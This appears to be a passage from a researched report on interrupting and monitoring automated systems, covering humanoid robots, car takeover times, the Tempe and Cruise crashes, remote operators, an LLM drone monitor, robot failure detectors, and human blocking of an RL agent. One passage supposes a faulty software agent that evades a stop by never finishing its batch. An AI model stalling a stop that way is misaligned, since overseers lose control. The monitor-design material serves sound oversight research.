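In her 2025 talk, Wise counted "zero" humanoids that were cooperatively safe, meaning able to share a space with people without working on the same object. In March 2026, Agility announced that it was on track to deliver the first one that year. *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (Agility Robotics, 2026) presented the fifth generation of Digit on 15 September.

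Digit 5 uses sensors and AI to detect people, then avoids them, stops or sits down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a demonstration in which it drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner. An independent controller on the robot can intervene without a cloud connection, which addresses the weakness of the old external controller. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility is also working with the safety company FORT Robotics on a pendant for stopping the robot and on systems that extend its awareness beyond its own sensors.

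However, Digit 5 does not yet routinely work among people. On 11 November 2026, MoveTheNeedle.news described cooperative safety as still a development objective. Agility expects to give the first customers access in the first half of 2027 and to make the robot generally available at the end of that year, before ISO 25785-1 is due. The logistics company GXO will use the previous model, Digit 4, when it starts at two new sites in early 2027.

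The commercial motive for removing the barriers is strong. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that a warehouse could not hold 150 robots if each needed its own plexiglass walls. The evidence that Digit can work safely without barriers is weak. A demonstration shows that the robot can kneel in time, but not how often it misses a person or kneels when nobody is there. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation, but its deployed robots worked behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence about encounters with people.

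Even 65,000 hours among people without a dangerous failure would be limited evidence, because at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as one failure in about 22,000 hours. Performance level d, which most robot arms need, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers therefore also have to analyse and test the safety system's components to support such a figure.

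### Stopping a software task halfway

A software task can also pass through a state that is worse than both its beginning and its end. In an invented example, an online shop stores its prices in euros, and a new version of its website expects them in cents. An agent has to multiply 10,000 prices by 100 and then switch to the new website. After 6,000 prices, an overseer responds to a false alarm by ending the agent's process. The old website now offers a €20 shirt for €2,000. Switching to the new website would correct that price, but any €20 shirt among the 4,000 unconverted prices would sell for 20 cents. Running the task again from the start would multiply the first 6,000 prices a second time.

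The agent could make all the changes in a single database transaction, so that the database discards them if the process ends early. If the task is too large for that, the agent can work in batches and record which ones it has finished. A stop would then take effect after the current batch, much as a category 1 stop lets a robot kneel before its power is cut. A program outside the agent should enforce a time limit, because a faulty agent could otherwise keep changing prices by never finishing its batch.

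The comparison with Digit is limited because an overseer has no time to think once a robot has lost its balance. A half-converted price list doesn't get worse while the overseer decides what to do, and taking the shop offline prevents customers from buying at the wrong prices. Many software tasks, such as searching files or drafting a text, can also be stopped at any moment without harm. An agent should get extra time to finish only if someone has established beforehand that the halfway state is dangerous, and the agent's own assurance that it is nearly done is not enough.

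## The automated car: how long a person needs to take over

Like a walking robot, a car travelling at speed has to stay under control until it has stopped in a suitable place. Many automated cars rely on the person in the driver's seat to do this, and that person may have had nothing to do for the past half hour.

The standards organisation SAE International divides automation into levels. At level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and intervene without being asked. At level 3 the driver may read or watch a film, and the car issues a takeover request when it reaches its limits. At level 4 the car has to manage without a driver, at least on certain roads or in certain weather.

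### Measuring takeover time

Most experiments on takeovers use a driving simulator. Participants sit with their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals while the simulated car drives itself, and many read, type or watch a film. Then an alarm sounds, or an obstacle such as two crashed cars appears in their lane. The computer measures how long they take to brake, steer or press a button. Many researchers stop timing when the wheel has turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved 10% of its travel.

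Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments on takeover time with 4,556 participants. Only five of the experiments used a real car. The average takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds depending on the test conditions, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. A car at 130 km/h covers 98 metres in 2.72 seconds.

The range is wide mainly because the experiments set very different tasks. The participants who took almost 20 seconds had a 60-second countdown, whereas people in another experiment who had to brake for a red stop sign needed 0.87 seconds. Drivers who have more time use more of it, for example to check the mirrors or adjust the seat. The slowest average therefore doesn't show that anyone needs 20 seconds, and the mean of 2.72 seconds partly reflects the tasks the experiments set.

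Comparisons within the same experiment give a better idea of what slows people down:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Doing a visual task with free hands | +0.29 s |
| Having one's eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Getting only a visual alert instead of a sound | +1.41 s |
| Having other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
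| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |

The figures for closed eyes, visual alerts, traffic and anticipation each come from five or fewer experiments. Age had no consistent effect, even between groups aged about 20 and about 70.

An average is also a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash, and it leaves out participants who never reacted. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues decline to derive a safe warning time from their data. Most of the experiments also tested people repeatedly, and practice may have made them faster. On a real road, a driver may get the first request after months without one.

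### Touching the controls and understanding the road

A driver who has touched the wheel may still not know what is happening. To take over properly, the driver has to look up, find the hazard, check for other cars, choose between braking and steering, and carry out the manoeuvre well. The usual measurement of takeover time ends when the driver first moves the controls, so it can miss a wrong decision or a skid.

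A fast reaction can be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which people under time pressure or heavy mental load reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. They also cite an earlier review in which drivers took over after 1.14 seconds on average when they had 3 seconds' warning, and after 3.04 seconds when they had 7. The drivers with more warning had time to look around before taking over.

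Reviews that take this into account recommend much more than 2.72 seconds. According to one that Zhang and colleagues summarise, anything below 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, 10 seconds is adequate. The time for deciding in the first section's timing condition should likewise run until the driver has chosen a suitable manoeuvre.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

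On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The following times come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

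| Time before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Drives at 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 s | Detects the woman by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looks down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" and expects no collision | Looks down |
| 1.5 s | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looks down |
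| 1.2 s | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | Looks down |
| About 1 s | Continues to suppress braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Watches the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages at 39 mph | Starts to steer |
| 0.7 s after impact | | Brakes |

The sensors worked, but the software misinterpreted what they measured. Whenever it reclassified the woman, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, which were the evidence that she was crossing the road. The software had to classify someone continuously as a pedestrian before it could predict that they would cross away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as one.

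Uber had programmed the one-second delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The delay applied whenever preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² each second. During the delay, the system checked the hazard again and the operator was supposed to take over, but no alarm sounded when the delay began. If hard braking could still prevent the collision after one second, the car braked hard. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed down gradually, rather than braking as hard as possible to soften the impact.

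The fear of false alarms was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. That fear explains why the system spent a second checking the hazard, but it hardly explains why the car then slowed only gently when the system still predicted a collision.

The timing condition shows how late both safeguards were. The car hit the woman 5.6 seconds after first detecting her. The system took 4.4 seconds to recognise the danger and then waited for 1 second. Even at full braking, the car would have needed another 2.1 seconds to stop, for a total of 7.5 seconds. The operator first touched the brake 6.3 seconds after the detection, which was after the impact.

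The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start braking. Takeovers took an average of 2.25 seconds in the urgent situations that Zhang and colleagues compiled, so an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash. The estimate is also cautious, because it sets aside the full 2.1 seconds for braking, although a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at constant speed. Full braking that began about 1.1 seconds before the impact could just have stopped the car in time.

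Removing only the delay would have helped little. At the permitted rate of increase, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds left. By a rough calculation, it would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved her, but Uber's system switched it off while driving the car because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated how its braking system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's path. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but tests by the British organisation Thatcham Research also found that the car either avoided a dummy or slowed down considerably.

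After the crash, Uber solved the radar problem and left Volvo's braking on. It also removed the delay, let braking force build up four times as fast and made the software keep the record of an object's path when its classification changed. Uber reported no additional false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets the conditions for approving cars that keep their lane on motorways without constant supervision. The original version took effect in January 2021 and allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. A revision that raised the limit to 130 km/h came into force on 4 January 2023, according to *UN Regulation No. 157*, the text published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe.

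When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request. The warning must intensify within 4 seconds. If the driver has not taken over after 10 seconds, the car may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². The car may begin the manoeuvre earlier if it or its driving system has a severe fault.

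At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in those 10 seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres, so if the driver doesn't respond, the car stops more than half a kilometre from where it made the request. At 60 km/h the total distance is about 200 metres.

Ten seconds is almost four times the average takeover time in the experiments, which leaves time for slow drivers and for a look in the mirrors. When the car issues the demand, it must also switch off whatever the driver was watching on its built-in screens, according to UNECE's introduction to an amendment. This requirement doesn't cover a phone in the driver's hand, although holding a device was one of the things that delayed people most.

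Some dangers give much less than 10 seconds' warning. In the version of the regulation that Lexploria reproduces, the minimum distance to the car in front is the speed multiplied by a time gap, which is 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. The average takeover takes longer than that. If the car in front brakes hard, the automated car must therefore brake by itself, and the regulation requires it to do so when a collision is imminent. The driver is responsible for problems that develop slowly, such as the approaching end of the motorway. In Tempe, Uber instead relied on the operator for the most urgent decision.

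The minimal risk manoeuvre can leave a car stationary in a motorway lane, where it is an obstacle for everyone behind it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), the revision that raised the speed limit also added provisions on lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres. Moving out of the lane is usually safer than stopping in it, but the car has to detect what is around and underneath it.

### The Cruise crash: pulling over with a person under the car

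On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran into her and stopped with her underneath. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact. Moments later the taxi pulled over to get out of traffic, as it was programmed to do after such an impact, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to about 11 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

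No human driver could have done much about the first impact. The taxi then caused further injuries with a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer. If it had stayed where it was, it would have blocked a lane until help arrived.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after a collision of this kind. California had already suspended the company's permits for driverless operation. The crash shows that no single state is safe for a car after every fault. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another car, but after hitting a pedestrian, the car should stay where it is until it has good evidence that no one is underneath.

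The timing condition does not capture this kind of failure because the taxi stopped quickly but then wrongly started moving again. A remote overseer would have had only moments to find out what had happened and forbid the second movement, so the car needed a rule against moving until someone had checked.

### What remote staff do in 2026

Driverless taxis and lorries have nobody on board to take over, but their operators employ people who can help remotely. In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use such staff. His office reported the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

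Nearly all the companies say that their remote staff only give advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says the lorry company's specialists can help with problems such as an unusual road closure, but have no access to the steering, brakes or accelerator. The lorry follows a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. Waymo, which runs the largest US fleet of driverless taxis, also says that its staff might suggest a path around an obstacle, but the car decides whether to take it.

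Tesla goes further and allows remote staff to drive a car directly as a last resort, according to its letter to the senator. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

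The low speeds matter because remote drivers see the road with a delay. At 10 mph, a car moves about 2 metres in half a second. At 70 km/h it would move almost 10 metres, and the driver would still be seeing the road from where the car was half a second earlier. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no comparable limit for remote advice.

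Connection delays differ between companies. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), messages typically take 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and staff in the United States, and 250 milliseconds if the staff are abroad. May Mobility reported an average delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. Tesla and Aurora gave the senator no figures.

When a car asks for advice, network delay is only a small part of the wait. Waymo told the senator in its letter that an answer takes "a matter of seconds", including the time a person needs to look at the scene. At 70 km/h, a car covers about 5 metres in 250 milliseconds and almost 100 metres in 5 seconds. Remote advice is therefore too slow to prevent an imminent collision. Waymo doesn't expect its staff to do so, since it has only about 70 people on duty for more than 3,000 cars and they don't watch the cars continuously.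 Most requests resolve themselves before anyone answers.

Waymo and Zoox say that their vehicles can find a place to pull over without help if the connection fails, and Aurora says the same of a lorry whose request for help goes unanswered. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff argue that this fallback shows how much the vehicles depend on people. It does show that they may need people to finish a journey, but whether they need people to stay safe depends on how reliably they can find a good place to stop. The companies assert this reliability in their letters but don't demonstrate it. All seven also declined to say how often their vehicles ask for help.

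At least one automated car has failed to reject bad advice, despite the promise that it would. The senator's office describes an accident board investigation into a Waymo taxi that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote employee gave the taxi incorrect information. The car's check on the advice is an action gate, and here it allowed a dangerous action. A faster connection would not necessarily have helped, because a quick answer can also be wrong.

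### Whether a person on standby is a useful safeguard

Reliable automation makes the standby driver's job harder. People who watch a system that rarely fails come to trust it and look less carefully, which psychologists call automation complacency. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants. The NTSB concludes that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and that they are less likely to notice a failure when failures are rare. A car that improves from one dangerous mistake a week to one a year may therefore not become proportionally safer, because its driver is less likely to catch each mistake.

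The Tempe operator had completed the test route 73 times in automated mode. On the night of the crash, her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console. Once, she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She was deliberately breaking the rules, not just losing concentration, and the accident board named her inattention as the probable cause.

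However, Uber had made such a lapse more likely. Five months earlier, it had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, who also had to record unusual events on a tablet. The company filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year, so it should have expected that there were more violations it hadn't caught.

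The best reply to the sceptics is that these conditions can change. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera system that alerts the second person when the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB welcomed the measures but said only that they begin to address the problem. It gave no measurements of how much more attentive the operators became.

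Training also seems promising, since people in the simulators were one second faster on their second takeover. Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing drivers better instead of inventing new kinds of alerts, and banning handheld devices where a takeover may be urgent. But the second takeover in the simulators usually came soon after the first, and a driver may have forgotten the lesson a year later. Regular practice would address this, as it does for airline pilots, although private drivers are unlikely to volunteer for it.

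In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues for a different approach, in which people have to monitor an automated system only on specific occasions. He says interventions should be exceptions, after which the system can resume its work, and a system that needs constant correction should be redesigned. His example is a driver who pauses an automatic parking manoeuvre while a group of small children walks past.

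That works because a parking car moves slowly and can wait safely. At 44 mph, the same driver would have to notice the children, understand the situation and brake within a few seconds, after perhaps months in which the car had needed no help. A person on standby is a reasonable safeguard if the car gives ample warning and can stop safely when the person doesn't respond. A car that needs a person to catch its mistakes within 2 seconds is not ready to drive without an attentive driver, and the company testing it has to make sure the driver is paying attention.

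## The drone with a slow safety monitor

A delivery drone may be able to land on a burning roof. Its camera finds the landing pad, its motors hold it steady and no sensor reports a fault. A language model can recognise the danger from a description of the scene, even if nobody wrote a rule about fires. Unlike the standby driver of an automated car, it doesn't become less attentive when nothing happens for months. But it may need several seconds to answer, and the drone keeps flying in the meantime.

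Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, measured these delays from a computer small enough for a drone to carry. GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average to answer over the internet when asked to reason step by step, and GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1. They assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds in their simulations. The drone in their illustrative flight averages 2.5 m/s, so it would cover 3.75 metres in 1.5 seconds and 47 metres in 18.9 seconds. The model may therefore choose a suitable field to land in after the drone can no longer reach it.

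The AESOP system restricts how the drone flies so that the language model's answer is still useful when it arrives. This lengthens the time to harm, much as a mail system does when it holds emails before sending them. The model is no faster, so the interrupt latency stays the same.

### A fast detector and a slow model

Before the flight, the developers collect scenes in which the drone operated safely. A small language model turns the description of each scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. During the flight, an object-recognition program describes what the camera sees, and the same model turns that description into an embedding. The detector compares it with the stored embeddings and raises an alarm if even the closest ones are too different. In most of the tests, Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 95% of the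 safe scenes would pass. Describing the scene and computing the embedding takes about 53 milliseconds, during which a drone at 2.5 m/s moves 13 centimetres.

This detector recognises only that a scene is unfamiliar, but it does so well, at least in text. Given written descriptions of scenes an air taxi might encounter, a model with 110 million parameters classified 93% correctly, compared with 86% for the far larger GPT-4 reasoning step by step. GPT-4 probably did worse because it had no record of what the aircraft normally encounters.

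An alarm triggers the slow model, which receives the description and a list of recovery plans, then either lets the drone continue or chooses one of the plans. This second step matters because many unfamiliar things are harmless. In the air taxi scenes, GPT-4 chose a recovery plan in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. It missed the other 11% of dangerous cases, so the slow model can also be wrong, though newer models would presumably do better.

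### How the planner keeps its options open

The planner recomputes the drone's route many times a second. It produces a normal route to the destination and a recovery plan for each of several recovery regions. A recovery region is a set of safe states, such as standing on an empty car park.

Let the normal route be plan 0 and the recovery plans be plans 1, 2 and so on. The command that plan i gives k time steps from now is uⁱ(k), the state it leads to is xⁱ(k), and its recovery region is Rⁱ. The planner may use only plans that meet three conditions:

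- xⁱ(T + 1) ∈ Rⁱ for every recovery plan i.
- uⁱ(0) = u⁰(0) for every recovery plan i.
- uⁱ(k) = uʲ(k) for all recovery plans i and j, and for every k from 0 to K.

The first condition requires every recovery plan to end in its region within the planning horizon, T. The second requires every recovery plan to start with the next command on the normal route, so the drone can take one more step towards its destination without losing any of the plans. The third requires all the recovery plans to give identical commands for a time K, the longest the slow model may take, before they branch apart.

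After an alarm, the planner keeps the recovery plans it offered to the slow model and counts down K and T. The drone can keep moving towards its destination, but only with commands that all the recovery plans share. In practice it usually slows down. In the simulations, K was 1.5 seconds and T was 4 seconds, so the drone had about 2.5 seconds to reach the chosen region if the slow model took the full 1.5 seconds to answer.

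Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will be in the chosen region within T + 1 time steps of the alarm. The proof assumes that the planner can find valid plans at the start, that the drone moves as predicted, and that the answer arrives within K. It doesn't show that the model chose the right region.

### The simulated and real flights

The researchers simulated 500 flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared 1 to 4 seconds after the start. The drone could move at up to 1.5 m/s in each direction. They compared AESOP with two other planners that used the same detector and the same slow model.

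| Planner | What it prepares before the answer arrives | Flights that reached the chosen region |
|---|---|---|
| Naive planner | Only the normal route | 15% |
| Fallback-safe planner | Recovery plans, with no allowance for the delay | 23% |
| AESOP | Recovery plans that stay open for 1.5 seconds | 100% |

One flight shows why the fallback-safe planner did so badly even though it always had recovery plans ready. When the alarm came, the drone could reach two grassy fields. The planner carried on as normal, and by the time the model returned its choice, the planner had replaced the fields with a rooftop and a car park further along. The model had chosen one of the fields, and the drone crash-landed on unsafe ground while trying to get back to it.

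AESOP's 100% follows from its design, as the researchers say. The simulation satisfied the assumptions of the proof, so the figure mainly confirms that the program works as intended. The comparison also omits an obvious alternative, braking and hovering at every alarm. A quadrotor can do that, and it might have saved many of the flights that the other two planners lost. AESOP's approach should be more valuable for a winged aircraft, which has to keep moving, or where alarms are so frequent that stopping for each one would take too long.

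The team also flew a real quadrotor that was supposed to land on a red box. When another drone was already on it, the quadrotor landed on a blue box instead, and when both boxes were occupied, it hovered in a holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground made it slow down until the model judged the keyboard harmless. These flights demonstrated a few situations and did not produce a success rate.

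For the real drone, Sinha and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 Turbo 500 queries and set K to 4.3 seconds, because 95% of the answers arrived within that time. The drone flew at less than 1 m/s, so it would travel less than 4.3 metres while waiting. Every answer during the flights came in time, but about one in 20 can be expected to arrive late. The researchers leave what the drone should do then for future work.

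### Robots that commit to several movements at once

AESOP relies on a conventional planner, to which engineers can add conditions. Many newer robots instead use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. A VLA usually produces an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot commits to as a whole. Black, Galliker and Levine explain in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) that chunks make movements more consistent but the robot less reactive. If a cup slips just after a chunk has begun, the robot still carries out the remaining movements, which were planned for a firm grip.

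Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, worked out how long such a robot takes to react to a sudden event. Let L be the time the model needs to compute a chunk and E the time the robot spends executing movements from it before switching to the next one. If the robot computes the next chunk while it is moving, then

L ≤ reaction time ≤ L + E.

The reaction is fastest if the event happens just before the model takes in a new image, and slowest if it happens just afterwards. On average, the reaction takes L + E/2. If the robot stands still while computing, the longest reaction time rises to 2L + E.

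With π0.5, a widely used VLA, and a modest graphics card, L was 0.30 seconds. The shortest workable chunk was 10 movements at 30 per second, so E was 0.33 seconds. The average reaction time was therefore 0.47 seconds and the longest 0.64. A better graphics card reduced L to 0.08 seconds and the average to 0.13. Faster hardware makes little difference when the robot commits to long chunks. With 30 movements at a time, E would be a full second, and the longest reaction time would be 1.30 seconds with the modest card and 1.08 with the better one.

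Shorter chunks can also hurt performance. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm pick cubes from a conveyor belt. An early version of their model worked best when the arm executed five movements before replanning, while a later version needed 15. The later version started each chunk slowly, so with frequent replanning the arm kept repeating the slow start. Pausing to compute also lowered the success rate. When the arm executed 10 movements at a time, methods that paused succeeded in 20% of trials, and methods that computed while moving succeeded in 60 to 75%. Each condition had only 15 to 20 trials, but the differences are large.

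An overseer therefore can't simply insist on the shortest possible chunks. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks each chunk while the robot is executing it. A second model predicts what the camera should see if the movements are working, and if the images keep differing from the prediction, the VLA rewrites the rest of the chunk. The robot still makes any old movements that are due before the new ones are ready. If rewriting takes 0.3 seconds and the robot makes 30 movements a second, it makes nine more before the correction is ready. If nine or fewer remain in the chunk, the correction comes too late to change any of them.

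In simulated kitchens, CheckVLA caught 77.9% of failures in time, with a threshold meant to allow a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. A version that ignored the planned movements caught 48.6%, presumably because it couldn't tell expected changes in the image from unexpected ones. The robot completed 36.1% of its tasks with CheckVLA and 27.6% when it replanned about equally often at fixed intervals. Better timing accounts for 3.9 points of that 8.5-point gain, and the rest came from changes to how the model rewrote chunks and remembered earlier steps.

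### Alarms that come too late

Other researchers have focused on reducing the computation a detector needs so that it can run all the time. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, trained a small network on the VLA's internal activity, using only the success or failure of each run as a label. Its alarms came close to when a run started to go wrong. It was 13.1% more accurate than a monitor based on a vision-language model and more than 2,000 times faster.

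*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compares successive chunks where they overlap, because a robot tends to stick to its plan when it is coping well but keeps changing it when it is failing. The method combines this signal with a check for unfamiliar internal activity, similar to AESOP's fast detector. On real robots, its scores ranged from 0.63 on a cup task to a perfect 1.00 on a kitchen task, with different VLAs. The score reflects both how many failures the method catches and how many of its alarms are genuine.

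Avoiding false alarms slows detection here as well. A robot that is working properly sometimes changes its plan, so Seligmann and colleagues average the disagreement over many chunks, with each new comparison counting for 10% of the average. If the disagreement suddenly jumps, the average takes seven comparisons, or 3.5 seconds at two chunks a second, to get halfway to the new level.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that pairs a statistical test for erratic movements with a vision-language model that checks whether the robot is making progress. The two catch different failures, but if either one alone can stop the robot, their false alarms can add up.

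*Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines two measures for such monitors: the share of successful runs in which they raise an alarm, and the average time they take to detect a failure. The average includes only detected failures, so a monitor that catches a few obvious failures early can look better than one that catches nearly all of them. Neither measure accounts for whether anyone could still have done something about the failure when it was detected.

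*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested when a failing robot could still recover. The researchers saved the state of a simulated robot every few steps, then went back to each saved state and tried different responses. In one set of 66 failed runs, only 14 contained a moment from which the robot had a reasonable chance of succeeding by carrying on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery, in which it froze, put down anything it was holding and pulled back before trying again. With the script, the last recoverable moment typically came at step 64 of 220. A simple monitor that raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress did so at step 133 on average.

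The late alarms are only partly due to the monitor, because the chance to recover passes so early that an alarm at a random moment would usually be too late as well. The script doesn't always help either. With a deliberately weakened VLA, it interrupted robots that would have recovered by themselves and reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated how many false alarms a monitor can raise and still be worth using if every alarm stops the robot and resets the task. They treated one reset as equivalent to ten typical successful runs. Even a monitor that recognised every failure at the first step would do more harm than good if it also stopped more than 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs. For the monitor in the example, the limit was about 1%, but it stopped 7.25%. In 1,000 attempts, it would cut short 121 failures, saving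 the equivalent of 11 resets, and interrupt 63 successful runs, losing the equivalent of about 78 resets.

These limits apply to failures that waste time. In every failed run, the robot ran out of steps and nothing broke. As with the humanoid Digit, a monitor is more worthwhile if a failure could injure someone or if the response to an alarm is gentler. When alarms started the scripted recovery instead of a reset, the monitors' net harm fell to between a third and a thirteenth of what it had been, although none clearly did better than not intervening with the two stronger VLAs. AESOP's alarm triggers an even milder response, since a false alarm normally just slows the drone for a few seconds.

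### Which conditions a software agent could meet

AESOP needs known recovery regions, a limit on the slow model's delay, and a detector that catches the anomaly. A software agent could most easily meet the requirement on delay. It usually doesn't need a limit, because an action gate can hold its next command until the slow model answers, whereas a drone can't stay in the air indefinitely.

The exceptions are tasks with outside deadlines. Suppose an agent is booking a flight for an employee, and a slow monitor is checking whether the conference has moved to another week. The airline will hold the fare for only 20 minutes. The agent can buy a refundable ticket, because the employee could still either travel or stay at home without losing the fare, but it should not buy a non-refundable one. Applied to such cases, AESOP's third condition means that while the monitor is still checking, the agent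 may take only steps that leave every recovery plan possible.

Holding the next command also does little good if a single command does too much. A script that sends 1,000 invoices is like an action chunk, because the agent commits to all 1,000 invoices at once. So the monitor has to read the script before the script runs.

Recovery regions exist for software tasks whose actions can be undone or compensated for, but not for irreversible ones. Robots have the same limitation. *CycleVLA* (2026) describes a robot that recovers by backing up to an earlier stage of its task, which assumes that it can reverse its actions. This could work after the robot takes a plate off a shelf, but not after it cracks an egg.

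Detection is the hardest condition to meet. If the fast detector misses an anomaly, nothing calls the slow model, and the recovery plans go unused. In simulated driving scenes, AESOP's smaller embedding model missed 31% of the anomalies and a larger one missed 5%, even with perfect descriptions of every object. With descriptions from a real object-recognition program, the larger model classified only about 70% of the scenes correctly. Even with perfect descriptions, its false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 19% on new routes.

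Unfamiliarity is probably an even weaker sign of danger for a software agent than for a drone. People give the agent new tasks every day, while a fraudulent invoice may differ from last month's genuine one only in the account number. But a software agent's commands have names, so developers can list the ones that pay, delete or send. No such list could cover every strange thing that might appear on a drone's landing pad. Some coding agents already pair a quick classifier with a slower one, and a fixed rule could send every listed command to the slower one, however ordinary the command looks.

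## Agents that are interrupted while they learn

Most of the robots and vehicles in the previous sections had finished learning before anyone needed to stop them. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more reward.

Learning by trial and error works well for a computer game, where an agent can lose a million times without doing harm. It is unacceptable when one error would be a catastrophe, because the agent learns to avoid an action only after trying it or something similar. For example, a self-driving car would have to hit pedestrians to learn to avoid them. Practice in a simulator can replace some of these errors, but people are hard to simulate. An agent can also start by imitating a careful human, but further trial and error may then lead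 it to dangerous actions.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person check an agent's moves as it learned to play three Atari games. The person saw each move the agent proposed and let harmless ones through. If a move would have been catastrophic, the person substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. Some coding agents now have this kind of action gate in everyday use, but here it operated during training.

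The person did this for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for another 12 to 24 hours with the game at full speed. They set its threshold for a very low false negative rate, accepting that it would also block some harmless moves.

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose an outcome in each game to count as one. Each was an outcome that a player can avert at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would not have qualified, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames before the point is lost.

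| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | One death per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 200 without oversight |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Blocking did not seem to slow down learning.

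The researchers also trained agents that were penalized for catastrophic moves but not blocked from making them. In Pong, the agent never stopped making these moves entirely, even though the penalty was larger than anything it could win. After mastering the game, it still attempted a catastrophic move about once in 80 games. The cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. The attempts stopped when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always choose the move it rated highest.

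### Where the Blocker failed

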